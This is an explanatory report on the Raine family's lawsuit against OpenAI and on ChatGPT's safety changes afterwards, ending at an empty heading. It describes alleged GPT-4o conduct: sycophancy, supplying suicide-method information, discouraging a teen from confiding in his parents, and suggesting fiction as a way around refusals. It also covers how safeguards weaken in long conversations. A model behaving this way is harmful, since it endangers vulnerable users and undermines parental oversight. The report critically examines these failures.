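# What OpenAI changed in ChatGPT after the Adam Raine lawsuit, and how the changes were judged

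## Adam Raine's death, the lawsuit and ChatGPT's safeguards at the time

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after about seven months of conversations with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, found the conversations when they searched his devices after his death. On 26 August 2025 they sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide and helped him plan it. OpenAI denies responsibility. It has since made several changes to how ChatGPT treats teenagers and people in distress. The Raines think the changes leave the main defect in place, while some adult users object that the company now watches and restricts them too much. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026).

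Most of what the public knows about Adam's use of ChatGPT comes from the family's side of the case. *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (Edelson, Wade-Scott, Scharg et al., 2025) describes him as one of four children, a basketball player who had taken up martial arts and was thinking about medical school. He began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for geometry, chemistry, history and Spanish, and soon also asked it about universities and the rules for new drivers. In late autumn he started to write about loneliness and about feeling nothing after two losses at home. In December he brought up suicide. The Raines allege that by March 2025 he was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT, often past two in the morning, and that he and ChatGPT eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day. They say he told ChatGPT of four suicide attempts between 22 March and 4 April, and that they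 could not see these conversations.

### What the Raines allege

Adam's conversations were with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024. The Raines allege that it gave Adam detailed information about suicide methods, advised him against opening up to his mother and, in his last days, offered to help with a farewell letter. According to their complaint, ChatGPT also suggested that he seek help, but then continued the conversation.

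The family attributes this to GPT-4o's design. The model stored personal details across chats, wrote sympathetic messages in the first person, and tended to flatter and agree with the user (sycophancy). The Raines argue that OpenAI chose these features to keep people talking. Relying on press reports, they also allege that Altman brought the launch forward to beat a Google event by one day, which cut months of planned safety testing to a week.

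The Raines' most specific charge concerns the signs of self-harm that OpenAI's software detected. The company's moderation system scores text and images for self-harm, violence and other categories. According to the complaint, it flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50 per cent confidence and 23 with more than 90. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025, and ChatGPT's memory recorded that he was 16. The Raines allege that no safeguard ended a conversation, notified his parents or forced a handover to human help, although ChatGPT refused outright when users asked for copyrighted texts.

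The Raines filed these figures on the first day of the case, before OpenAI had to hand over any internal records, and their lawyers do not explain how they obtained the scores. The lawyers name OpenAI's Moderation API, which is available to outside developers, so they may have run the transcripts through it afterwards. In that case, the scores would show what OpenAI's technology was able to detect, which is still damaging, but not what it registered at the time. The lawyers also count 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT, but the second count is less telling than it seems because it would include any reply urging him to call a suicide helpline. The last photograph that Adam uploaded, hours before his death, scored 0 per cent for self-harm. An automatic stop that checked only single messages would therefore have missed it, though one that took the previous months into account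 would not have needed the photograph as a trigger.

One comparison in the complaint draws on OpenAI's own published test results. With single prompts, GPT-4o had a perfect score in the category of self-harm instructions. In tests with several rounds of conversation, which OpenAI published alongside its next model, GPT-5, in August 2025, GPT-4o scored 73.5 per cent. The Raines infer that OpenAI had checked the model almost entirely on one-off questions while building it for long exchanges. They also point to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, which required refusals on self-harm but also required the model to assume good intentions. (The family later filed *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint* and charged that OpenAI had weakened its rules on the subject before Adam died.)

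The Raines bring seven claims. Two allege strict product liability, which makes a manufacturer liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. One of these concerns ChatGPT's design and the other its lack of warnings. Two more allege negligence on the same points. The fifth, under California's Unfair Competition Law, alleges among other things that OpenAI in effect practised psychology without a licence. A wrongful death claim covers the parents' own loss, and a survival action covers the claims Adam could have brought had he lived.

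Besides damages, the parents want a court order with eight parts:

- mandatory age verification;
- parental consent and parental controls for minors;
- an automatic end to conversations that turn to methods of self-harm or suicide;
- reports to parents when a minor expresses suicidal thoughts;
- refusals on such methods that no user can get around;
- prominent warnings about psychological dependency;
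- no marketing to minors without safety disclosures;
- quarterly audits by an independent monitor.

### Model, classifier and product feature

Developers can build a safeguard into the model, run a classifier alongside it, or add safety features to the product. These three kinds of safeguard fail in different ways.

The model is the neural network that writes the replies. Once it has learned to produce text, the developer trains it further on examples and ratings of good and bad answers. This makes it more likely to respond to a message about suicide with sympathy and a helpline number, and to refuse a request for a method, but no fixed rule guarantees either response. The model writes each reply based on the conversation so far, and a long enough conversation can lead it to depart from this training.

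A classifier is a separate program that scores a message or a draft reply for risk. The developer decides which score triggers an action and what that action is, such as a block, a warning or a review by a person. Lowering the threshold catches more real danger but also interrupts more novelists, nurses and people in mourning. By the Raines' figures, a threshold of 90 per cent would have caught 23 of Adam's messages, and one of 50 per cent would have caught 181.

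Product features such as pop-ups that suggest a break, buttons that call a helpline and settings pages for parents are ordinary software, so they don't become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. But many of them leave the decision with the user, who can dismiss the pop-up.

ChatGPT already had safeguards before the suit. OpenAI described them in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which it published on the day the Raines filed (Watwe, 2025, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). Since early 2023 the company had trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and to answer with sympathy. Classifiers blocked replies that broke this training, with stronger protection for minors and for people who had not logged in. ChatGPT referred users who expressed suicidal intent to the 988 line in the United States, Samaritans in Britain and an online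 directory elsewhere. OpenAI explained that these referrals were part of the model's trained behaviour, so they depended on the model holding to its training.

The post also described a small team of human reviewers. The team read conversations in which someone planned to harm other people, and could alert the police. OpenAI mentioned no such review for self-harm, and wrote that it did not refer those cases to the police because it wanted to respect users' privacy.

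OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) had introduced the break reminders three weeks earlier, on 4 August, and conceded that GPT-4o had at times failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Most of the other measures it announced were still to come, including tools to detect distress, more cautious behaviour when users ask about big personal decisions, and an advisory group of experts. More than 90 physicians had helped to write criteria for judging long conversations. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model later that month. By OpenAI's measure, it gave over 25 per cent fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies. It also introduced safe completion, a training method that teaches the model to help as far as is safe and withhold the dangerous part of an answer.

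ChatGPT had no parental controls while Adam was using it. OpenAI promised them on the day the lawsuit was filed, four months after his death.

In the same post, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the safety training could degrade as a conversation grew. ChatGPT might point to a hotline when a user first mentioned suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that the training should have prevented. OpenAI also said its classifiers sometimes underrated the severity of content, so some that should have been blocked got through. The post did not name Adam, but both weaknesses match what his parents allege.

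An outside test that appeared the same day gives partial support. Fortune (2025) reported that Ryan McBain of the research organisation RAND and his co-authors had written 30 questions about suicide, graded them by risk with the help of psychiatrists and clinical psychologists, and put them to ChatGPT and two other chatbots. All three regularly refused the six riskiest questions, but their answers varied on slightly less direct high-risk questions. The test used stand-alone questions, so it can't show how ChatGPT behaved after months of daily use, which is the situation in dispute.

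### OpenAI's answer and the family's reply

OpenAI answered the suit on 25 November 2025. In the filing, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company mainly argues that the full chat history shows the death "was not caused by ChatGPT", since Adam had described recurring suicidal thoughts from several years before he first used it. According to PC Gamer, OpenAI also said that he had looked for information on suicide elsewhere and had told ChatGPT about repeated cries for help to people in his life.

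Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts are hardly in dispute, since the complaint itself quotes him as dating them to about age 11. But the Raines plead that ChatGPT was a "substantial factor" in his death, which allows for other causes, so his history alone doesn't rebut the claim.

OpenAI also says ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources or trusted people more than 100 times. This is also consistent with the family's account, in which such suggestions come up repeatedly. The two sides disagree about how much a referral is worth if, as the Raines allege, ChatGPT went on in the same conversation to help with what the referral was meant to prevent. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's lawyers say Adam got past the warnings by disguising his intentions. The Raines anticipated this argument in their original filing, alleging that ChatGPT itself had offered fiction as an acceptable reason for asking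 and that Adam had already made his state of mind plain.

OpenAI's terms of use prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm and tell users not to rely on its output as a sole source of truth. In the passage that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes, OpenAI attributes the harm at least in part to Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". "Unforeseeable" looks like the weakest of these terms, because OpenAI had been training its models for this kind of conversation since early 2023, and the Raines' design claim covers any use that a maker could reasonably have foreseen. How far a contract term counts against a 16-year-old is a separate question for the court.

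Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called OpenAI's answer to the lawsuit disturbing and said the company had no explanation for the last hours of Adam's life, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* (2025). He and the family also accuse OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o despite concerns about its flattery and safety.

The chat transcripts are important to the case, and each side has in effect accused the other of leaving things out. OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the Raines had quoted the chats selectively, and that it had filed the transcripts under seal because they were sensitive. It added on 17 December that the family wanted to keep only a selected portion sealed, and that it would follow the court's decision on what to make public.

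### Where the case stands in December 2026

In San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), dated 3 February, Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to coordinate 12 California cases against OpenAI, including the Raines'. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) gives the number as 13. Murphy declined to include another case for lack of proper notice, which may explain the difference. Coordination puts cases from different counties before one judge, who can settle shared questions of evidence and law once. OpenAI supported the petition, while Matthew Raine and one other plaintiff, First County Bank, opposed it. The order also halted all the cases until a coordination trial judge took over, and in the meantime barred motions over evidence and challenges to the pleadings.

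By 1 December 2026 the group had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would take it outside product liability law. A ruling for OpenAI on this question would threaten the Raines' two strict liability claims. Their negligence claims should be less exposed, since service providers can also owe a duty of care.

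No jury has yet weighed the family's allegations or OpenAI's defence. The February order set no trial date, and none for the Raine case appears to be public. Darrow interviewed the parents for *California family pushes for AI chatbot protections after son's death* while two bills on children's use of chatbots were moving through the California legislature. At that time, the suit was still under way and OpenAI still denied responsibility.

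## OpenAI's case: layered safeguards, and what it promised and delivered

Outside court, OpenAI has defended ChatGPT mainly through posts on its website, beginning with one published the day the Raines sued. Much of its defence is that most people come to ChatGPT for help with homework, lab results or preparing for a hard conversation, while some come in distress and very few are in danger. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) contrasts hundreds of millions of safe interactions a day with the "much rarer" cases that call for caution.

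Dangerous conversations are harder to detect than it sounds because they are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one conversation in 10,000 is dangerous, and that a classifier catches 95 per cent of those but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. In a million conversations it would find 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. If every alarm ended the conversation or called a parent, nearly everyone affected would be in no danger, such as a student reading *Hamlet* or someone having a bad day. This is probably the best argument for graded responses over automatic stops.

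The argument is weaker in a case like Adam's, because the calculation treats each conversation in isolation, whereas the Raines count hundreds of messages from one account that OpenAI's technology scored as self-harm. One person would seldom trigger that many false alarms, except perhaps a novelist writing about self-harm. With 900 million weekly users, even one in 10,000 is 90,000 people a week.

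OpenAI also argues that keeping teenagers away from ChatGPT would deprive them of its benefits. In OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), a high school maths teacher in Miami points out that some students have nobody at home to help when they get stuck. The company also cites Crystal Yang, a teenager in Texas who used ChatGPT to help develop audio games for blind students, which now have 200,000 users. Munmun De Choudhury, a computing professor who later joined OpenAI's advisory council, was more cautious about the benefits for lonely people. She told the New York Times in April 2025 that a bond with a machine can be better than no connection at all, according to *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included* (Belanger, 2025).

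OpenAI picked the success stories, so they don't show how often teenagers benefit or come to harm. They also don't address the Raines' demand, which is for a court order that would set conditions on minors' use without ending it. They respond more directly to the *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026 by the Youth AI Safety Institute. The institute, part of the children's media organisation Common Sense Media, wants teenagers off ChatGPT until OpenAI can offer them a safe version.

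Before the family sued, OpenAI had already stated its position on the charge that it built ChatGPT to keep people talking. It wrote on 4 August 2025 that it cared more about whether people got what they came for than about how long they spent, and that less time in the product was often a good sign. But it also said it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and by that measure someone who confides in ChatGPT every night would count as a satisfied user.

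### Several safeguards instead of one

On 26 August, OpenAI described its approach as defence in depth, in which one safeguard makes up for the failure of another.

Layered safeguards can greatly reduce harmful answers if the model and the classifier fail independently. For example, if the model gives a harmful answer in one dangerous exchange in ten, and the classifier misses one harmful answer in ten, only one dangerous exchange in a hundred goes wrong. But if the same conversations defeat both, the classifier adds little.

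OpenAI admitted in the same post to weaknesses in long conversations and in its classifiers. The two are more serious in combination, because the classifiers are needed most when the effect of the model's training has weakened. OpenAI said it was strengthening the training and adjusting the classifiers' thresholds, but it gave no figures for how often either had failed.

OpenAI also did not say when it learned of the weakness in long conversations, only that it had done so "over time". The date could matter in court, because the Raines' negligence claims depend partly on what OpenAI knew, or should have known, while Adam was using ChatGPT.

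OpenAI also admitted to narrower gaps. Its safeguards had concentrated on acute self-harm, so ChatGPT might not recognise other dangers. For example, if a user felt invincible after two nights without sleep, ChatGPT might even encourage the idea by responding with curiosity. OpenAI was working on an update to GPT-5 that would make ChatGPT explain the danger and recommend rest. The company had also begun with one ideal behaviour for all users, and added protections for users it knew were minors only as ChatGPT grew.

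### The 120-day plan

A week after the Raines sued, OpenAI published its plans for the next 120 days, through 31 December, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). It planned to help people in more kinds of crisis, make emergency services and experts easier to reach, connect users with people they trust, and protect teenagers better.

OpenAI set a firm deadline only for parental controls. Within a month, parents would be able to link their account to a teenager's, control how ChatGPT responded, switch off features such as memory, and be notified if the system detected acute distress. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) added blackout hours, during which a teenager can't use ChatGPT. It called the controls the most reliable option for families until OpenAI could estimate users' ages.

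To help people in distress, OpenAI would also "soon" start routing some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. In its tests, reasoning models had applied safety guidelines more consistently and been harder to manipulate. Routing could therefore help with the gradual weakening of its safeguards that OpenAI had admitted to, but only if the system detected the distress. A blocking classifier also depends on detection, so both can miss the same person.

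OpenAI promised to launch as many of the improvements as possible before the end of the year but warned that some would take longer, so the 120 days were not a firm deadline for all of them.

### Teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom

In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, published on 16 September, Altman (2025) gives the clearest account of how OpenAI ranks these values. Altman wants adults to have strong privacy and wide freedom. He compares conversations with ChatGPT to those with a doctor or lawyer and calls for similar legal protection, with exceptions for the gravest risks, such as a threat to someone's life. In those cases, automated monitoring could lead to review by a person. In his hardest example of freedom, ChatGPT should not give an adult instructions for suicide by default, but it should help an adult write a story that depicts one.

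Altman puts safety ahead of both for teenagers. He said ChatGPT would not discuss suicide or self-harm with them, even for creative writing. This rule is directly relevant to the Raine case because the family alleges that ChatGPT told Adam that writing fiction was an acceptable reason to ask about these subjects.

Altman also wrote that if a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to contact the parents and, if it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent, the authorities. For minors, this reversed, at least on paper, the company's August policy of not referring self-harm cases to the police. In its post on age prediction the same day, OpenAI made a weaker commitment, writing only that it "may" involve law enforcement if it couldn't reach a parent.

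These safeguards protect only the teenagers OpenAI can identify. If the system is unsure of someone's age, it applies the rules for minors, so some adults are restricted too. In some cases or countries, OpenAI might also ask for identity documents, which Altman called a privacy compromise for adults but a worthy one.

The comparison with doctors gives OpenAI only limited support. Altman asks for the confidentiality that doctors give patients, but does not discuss the duty of care that comes with it.

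### The expert council and the physicians

OpenAI often points to its outside advisers as evidence that it takes the problem seriously. The Expert Council on Well-Being and AI grew out of informal consultations earlier in 2025 and had eight members when OpenAI presented it on 14 October. It advises on broad questions, such as what a healthy relationship with AI looks like. The Global Physician Network has more than 250 doctors who have practised in 60 countries. It works more directly on the product, including research on how the models should behave in mental health conversations.

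The expert council and the physician network have both influenced some details. According to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), individual council members helped the company decide which parental controls to build first and how to word alerts to parents. Clinicians in the physician network advised on when ChatGPT should create a safety summary and how long it should use the summary. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) also credits more than 170 mental health experts with helping to reduce inadequate replies by 65 to 80 per cent, by OpenAI's own measure.

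But neither group can stop a launch, and OpenAI says it remains responsible for the decisions. In January 2026, the council unanimously opposed a planned "adult mode" that would allow sexual content, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report. Members feared emotional dependency and expected minors to get access. One pointed to users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT.

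OpenAI had already told the council it would go ahead. In early March it postponed the launch indefinitely, mainly to concentrate on other products, though it also cited internal concerns and technical problems. The advisers may have contributed to the delay, but no public evidence shows that their opposition was decisive.

The council's membership also drew criticism. Belanger noted that it had no suicide prevention specialist, although dozens of experts in that field had urged OpenAI a month earlier to consult people with such experience. However, one council member, De Choudhury, had studied how well chatbots recognise suicidal behaviour, and found in 2023 that they did so only about half the time. By May 2026, OpenAI was also drawing on suicide prevention experts in its physician network.

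In June 2026, OpenAI's website listed six council members, two fewer than before. It no longer listed Sara Johansen, founder of Stanford's Digital Mental Health Clinic, or Andrew Przybylski, a professor of human behaviour and technology.

### What OpenAI delivered

OpenAI met its one firm deadline. It introduced the parental controls on 29 September 2025, according to *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* by the youth safety consultant Vaishnavi J (2025). It was already testing routing by then. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced on Willison's blog (2025) that ChatGPT might switch models for individual messages on sensitive and emotional topics.

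The other features took longer. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced on 20 January that the rollout of age prediction had begun and that the EU would follow within weeks. In February OpenAI was still promising a trusted contact feature "soon", and it launched the feature on 7 May in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). A week later it announced safety summaries, which carry warning signs from one conversation to another.

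OpenAI has only partly delivered one-click access to emergency services, and someone who needs an ambulance still has to call for one. According to OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT*, users can reach local helplines through one-click messages, which OpenAI provides with its partner ThroughLine.

| Promise | Date made | Date delivered | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parental controls | 26 August 2025, with a one-month deadline set on 2 September | 29 September 2025 | Available, and extended in August 2026. Youth AI Safety Institute testers often received no alert |
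| Routing to reasoning models | 2 September 2025 | In testing by 28 September 2025 | Unclear. OpenAI did not include it in a list of safeguards in May 2026 |
| Age prediction | 16 September 2025 | Rollout from 20 January 2026 | In use. Youth AI Safety Institute test accounts registered as adults never switched to the teenage version |
| Trusted contacts | 26 August 2025, as an idea OpenAI was exploring | 7 May 2026 | Available to adults. No evidence of a version for teenagers |
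| One-click emergency access | 26 August 2025 | Local helplines by May 2026; no evidence of direct access to emergency services | Partly delivered |
| Network of licensed therapists | 26 August 2025, as an idea OpenAI was exploring | No evidence of delivery | No sign of a launch |
| Protection across conversations | 26 August 2025, as research | 14 May 2026 | Safety summaries cover self-harm and harm to others |

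The latest public evidence on these features dates from May to October 2026, so some of them may have changed since. Routing is the hardest to judge because OpenAI's May list doesn't mention it, but the list was a short summary, so the omission may not mean that OpenAI dropped the feature.

The wording of OpenAI's plans was a fairly good guide to what it would deliver. It said parental controls were coming soon, and it released them. It said it was only "exploring" a therapist network and warned that this would take time, so it is hard to call the missing network a broken promise. The exception is one-click access to emergency services, which OpenAI said it would add. The helpline messages fall short of that.

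By the end of the 120 days, OpenAI had launched parental controls, started testing routing, updated its default model and set up the council. Age prediction followed about three weeks later. Trusted Contact and safety summaries came more than four months after the period ended, though OpenAI had never promised either by December. Safety summaries address the situation closest to the one the Raines describe, in which danger builds up over months of separate chats, but they arrived more than eight months after OpenAI acknowledged the need for them.

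The trade-off between safety and usefulness doesn't seem to explain the delay. When OpenAI tested safety summaries in ordinary chats, it found no meaningful preference between replies written with and without them. Privacy is a more serious concern, because OpenAI has to keep notes on some people's worst moments, though only for a limited time.

Trusted Contact was also narrower than the original idea. In August 2025, OpenAI was exploring whether teenagers could name their own emergency contact, with parental oversight. The feature it launched is for adults, while alerts about teenagers go to a linked parent. OpenAI has not announced a way for teenagers to choose someone else, such as an aunt.

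### How far the lawsuit caused the changes

OpenAI says that part of the 120-day plan was already under way and that it will keep improving its technology "independent of any litigation". Its earlier announcements support this for some of the changes.

The break reminders, the physicians' criteria for long conversations and GPT-5 all predate the filing. By 4 August 2025, OpenAI had also withdrawn an update that made ChatGPT too agreeable and was assembling the advisory group that became the council. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), the company had already announced work on better tests for conversations about emotional distress when GPT-5 launched. The October update to the default model therefore grew out of work OpenAI had announced before the suit.

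On 4 August, OpenAI did not mention parental controls, age prediction, trusted contacts, one-click emergency access or the therapist network. It announced all of them between 26 August and 16 September. Parental controls, alerts to parents and an age check also resemble measures that the Raines want the court to order, although these are common demands on any service that teenagers use.

OpenAI said it had begun building "more ways for families to use ChatGPT together" earlier in 2025. This is plausible, because the parental controls launched within five weeks of the filing, and a company would struggle to design, build and test them from scratch in that time. But OpenAI made the claim after the family sued, and the quick launch could also mean that it rushed the work.

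OpenAI comes close to conceding the point about timing. In its post of 26 August, it explained that it had planned to write about distress after its next major update, but that recent cases of people using ChatGPT in acute crises had persuaded it to share more now. It did not name the Raines. The post is so detailed that OpenAI had probably drafted much of it before the complaint was filed, though it may have known that the suit was coming.

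Other pressures on OpenAI make it harder to isolate the suit's effect. Before the Raines sued, a judge had let most of a similar case against another chatbot company, Character.AI, proceed, as Watwe reported. OpenAI therefore already had reason to worry about its legal exposure. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry in September, before OpenAI presented its council, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI forms expert council to bolster safety measures after FTC inquiry*. Altman's statement on teenagers coincided with a Senate hearing on the risks of AI companions, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will tighten ChatGPT safety rules for teens* (2025). Publicity around Adam's death may have added to the pressure from the inquiry and the hearing.

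The lawsuit and the attention it drew most likely led OpenAI to announce changes sooner and give family features higher priority. The improvements to the model would probably have come anyway, though perhaps more slowly. It is harder to tell whether age prediction would have, because OpenAI has not pointed to any work on it from before the filing. Product plans from the first half of 2025 would show which features already had staff and a launch date, but OpenAI has not published them.

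## The Raine family's case: the changes do not fix the product

Adam's parents accept that OpenAI has changed ChatGPT since they sued, but they think it has changed the wrong things. Their lawyers, Edelson PC, argued this at length in the *First Amended Complaint*, which they filed on 22 October 2025, about three weeks after OpenAI introduced parental controls. They dismissed the new measures as cosmetic and meant for public relations. The family believes the fault lies in how OpenAI designed ChatGPT to respond when someone talks about suicide, and that parental controls do not change that design.

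### Why the family thinks settings can't cure the fault

California law has two tests for a defective product design, and the Raines argue that GPT-4o fails both. A design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use, or if its danger outweighs its benefits. The Raines write that no reasonable consumer would expect a chatbot to win a child's trust and then supply instructions for suicide, as they allege GPT-4o did. They add that a safer design was obviously possible, because ChatGPT already refused some other requests outright.

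Both tests concern the product the user gets. Parental controls change it only for teenagers whose parents have found the controls, understood them and linked the accounts. Adam's parents did not know what he was telling ChatGPT, so they would have had little reason to look for such a setting. This is the most persuasive part of the family's case, because parents whose teenager is hiding a crisis need the controls more than most parents do but are less likely to know it.

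The Raines also object that a teenager can open an account without a parent's consent, and they cite a Washington Post reporter who got around the controls within minutes. They go too far when they write that the controls did not alert parents when a child discussed self-harm or suicide. OpenAI had included safety notifications for acute distress, though these may be too narrow or too unreliable.

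The lawyers argue more broadly that parental controls, advisory councils and content filters all operate "downstream" of OpenAI's decision to let ChatGPT talk about self-harm at all. An alert to a parent can't undo a reply that the teenager has already read. OpenAI can answer that it has also worked on the replies themselves, including in the October 2025 update, which by its own measure greatly reduced inadequate ones. But the family wants OpenAI to bring back a strict rule that the family says it removed.

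### The charge that OpenAI loosened its rules

In August 2025 the Raines accused OpenAI of rushing GPT-4o to market. In October they added that OpenAI had deliberately removed suicide safeguards twice before Adam died. Their lawyers said this changed the case from one of reckless indifference to one of intentional misconduct, which could raise the damages, according to Ostrovsky (2025) in Time.

The Raines begin their account with OpenAI's July 2022 guidelines, which required ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content with a reply such as "I can't answer that". OpenAI replaced these guidelines with the first Model Spec on 8 May 2024, five days before it launched GPT-4o. It published a major revision on 12 February 2025, two months before Adam's death. The Raines allege that each change put engagement ahead of users' safety.

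Readers can check much of this against three versions of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, dated 2024, 12 February 2025 and 27 October 2025. The last appeared five days after the amended complaint.

| Document | Rule on self-harm | Rule on staying in the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines, July 2022 (as quoted by the Raines) | Refuse requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm | None quoted |
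| Model Spec, 8 May 2024 | Must not encourage or enable self-harm | "Should not" change or quit the conversation |
| Model Spec, 12 February 2025 | Same ban, moved to a section on risky situations. Urge immediate help if danger is imminent | "Should never" change or quit the conversation |
| Model Spec, 27 October 2025 | Same ban, which now also covers indirect signs of suicidal intent | "Should never" change or quit the conversation |

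The Raines are right about the instruction to stay in the conversation. It appeared in May 2024 and became firmer in February 2025. OpenAI's example answer to a question about suicide methods also shifted towards continuing the conversation. The 2024 answer was a brief refusal that began to point towards help. The 2025 answer was still a refusal, but it was much warmer and ended with an invitation to keep talking.

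But OpenAI kept its ban on helping with self-harm. In both versions that were current during Adam's conversations, the model "must not encourage or enable self-harm". OpenAI ranks its instructions, and in February 2025 this ban had the highest rank. The advice on mental health conversations, including the line about never quitting, ranked lower, so the model was supposed to follow the ban if the two conflicted.

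The family's press summary, *News Alert* (2025), wrongly says that the February revision reduced the ban to a call for care, so that ChatGPT could help as long as death was not imminent. The February text contains no such exception. The lawyers are more careful in the complaint, where they acknowledge the ban but call it ineffective because OpenAI had also instructed the model to continue conversations while its safeguards weakened.

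They also seem to overstate how strict the old rule was. They say it barred any discussion of suicide, but the passage they quote covers requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. A teenager who writes that he feels like dying isn't obviously asking for any of that. OpenAI says it had trained its models to respond to such messages with sympathy since early 2023, more than a year before GPT-4o. It said so only after the family sued, so saved conversations from 2022 and 2023 would be better evidence of how ChatGPT behaved.

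### Did the new rules change how ChatGPT treated Adam?

The Raines point to how Adam's use of ChatGPT changed after February 2025. By their count, he went from a few dozen chats a day in January to 300 a day in April, and the share containing self-harm language rose from 1.6 to 17 per cent. The timing fits their account, but it would also fit a teenager whose condition was getting worse for other reasons. By the family's own figures, the number of flagged messages was already rising from December.

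The figures also need careful reading. Seventeen per cent of 300 chats a day is about 50, but the count in the complaint is just over 20 messages flagged for self-harm per week in April. The lawyers must be using two definitions, perhaps a list of words for one figure and OpenAI's classifier for the other.

A bigger gap in the argument is that OpenAI could publish a rule without training a model on it. In the introduction to the May 2024 version, OpenAI wrote that it had not yet used the document in its current form, though parts of it came from existing training guidelines. So the launch of GPT-4o five days later doesn't prove that the new wording shaped the model. OpenAI's training records would show which instructions it used and when.

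The Raines argue that ChatGPT followed the February rules closely when it acknowledged Adam's feelings, reassured him and kept him talking. The tone they describe resembles those instructions. But if ChatGPT also gave him information on methods and offered to help with a farewell letter, as they allege, it broke the rule against enabling self-harm. On the public documents, their original charge looks stronger than the new one. It is easier to believe that OpenAI released a model without checking whether it would keep to the rules in long conversations than that it meant to permit such help. The family doesn't need to prove intent to win on strict liability or negligence, though proof of it would help them get punitive damages.

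The lawyers call OpenAI's explanation that safeguards weaken over long conversations a distraction from the missing refusal rule, and say that ChatGPT often gave Adam no warning even in the first exchange on a subject. Elsewhere in the same complaint, they use OpenAI's admission about long conversations as evidence that it knew of a defect. ChatGPT could have had both weakening safeguards and wrong instructions, but the two problems need different repairs. More robust training would address the first, but would only make the model follow wrong instructions more faithfully.

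### What OpenAI replied

OpenAI declined to discuss the specifics of the amended complaint and said it continually refines its systems, according to eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death*. That response doesn't address the comparison of the rules. OpenAI's other statements give a better idea of why it has not returned to flat refusals.

When OpenAI announced the February 2025 revision, it cited intellectual freedom as a reason, arguing that AI should let people explore and debate difficult subjects without arbitrary restrictions. The Raines attribute the same changes to a drive for engagement. A company would be unlikely to state that motive publicly, so the announcement is weak evidence against it. The examples in the Model Spec help OpenAI's case slightly more. In one reply marked as wrong, the chatbot tells a suicidal person that it is uncomfortable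 with the subject and suggests talking about something else. The instruction not to quit the conversation was therefore aimed at least partly at preventing such brush-offs.

In October 2025 OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT can offer people a supportive space to work through their feelings and guide them towards friends, family or a professional. The family cites clinicians who wanted ChatGPT to do much less. In an open letter of 17 September 2025, they recommended that it respond to any suicidal thoughts by saying that it is not human, that it can't provide the support the person needs, and that the person should contact someone they trust or a helpline. The Model Spec of 27 October still marked a similar reply as a violation. In that reply, the chatbot says it is not a therapist, encourages the user to find one and gives a helpline number.

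OpenAI and the Raines disagree about what helps a person in crisis, and a court can't settle that by comparing versions of a document. OpenAI's approach makes sense if a sympathetic conversation keeps someone safe until they reach another person, but it is dangerous if the conversation takes that person's place, as the Raines believe it did for Adam.

OpenAI has since addressed some of the family's narrower objections. The Raines alleged that GPT-4o assumed innocent intent with each new message, whatever Adam had already told it. The October 2025 Model Spec tells the model to respond with concern to an ordinary question if the context strongly suggests that a life is at risk. In 2026 OpenAI said it trains ChatGPT to connect an ambiguous request with earlier signs of distress, and to refuse if necessary. OpenAI's Under-18 Principles also call for extra care when a teenager asks ChatGPT to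 keep unsafe behaviour secret, which bears on the allegation that ChatGPT discouraged Adam from confiding in his mother.

OpenAI revised the document again on 18 August 2026. The summary in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) lists clearer principles on how the model should relate to teenagers, but does not list a return to the strict refusal the family wants.

### What the family asked the court to order

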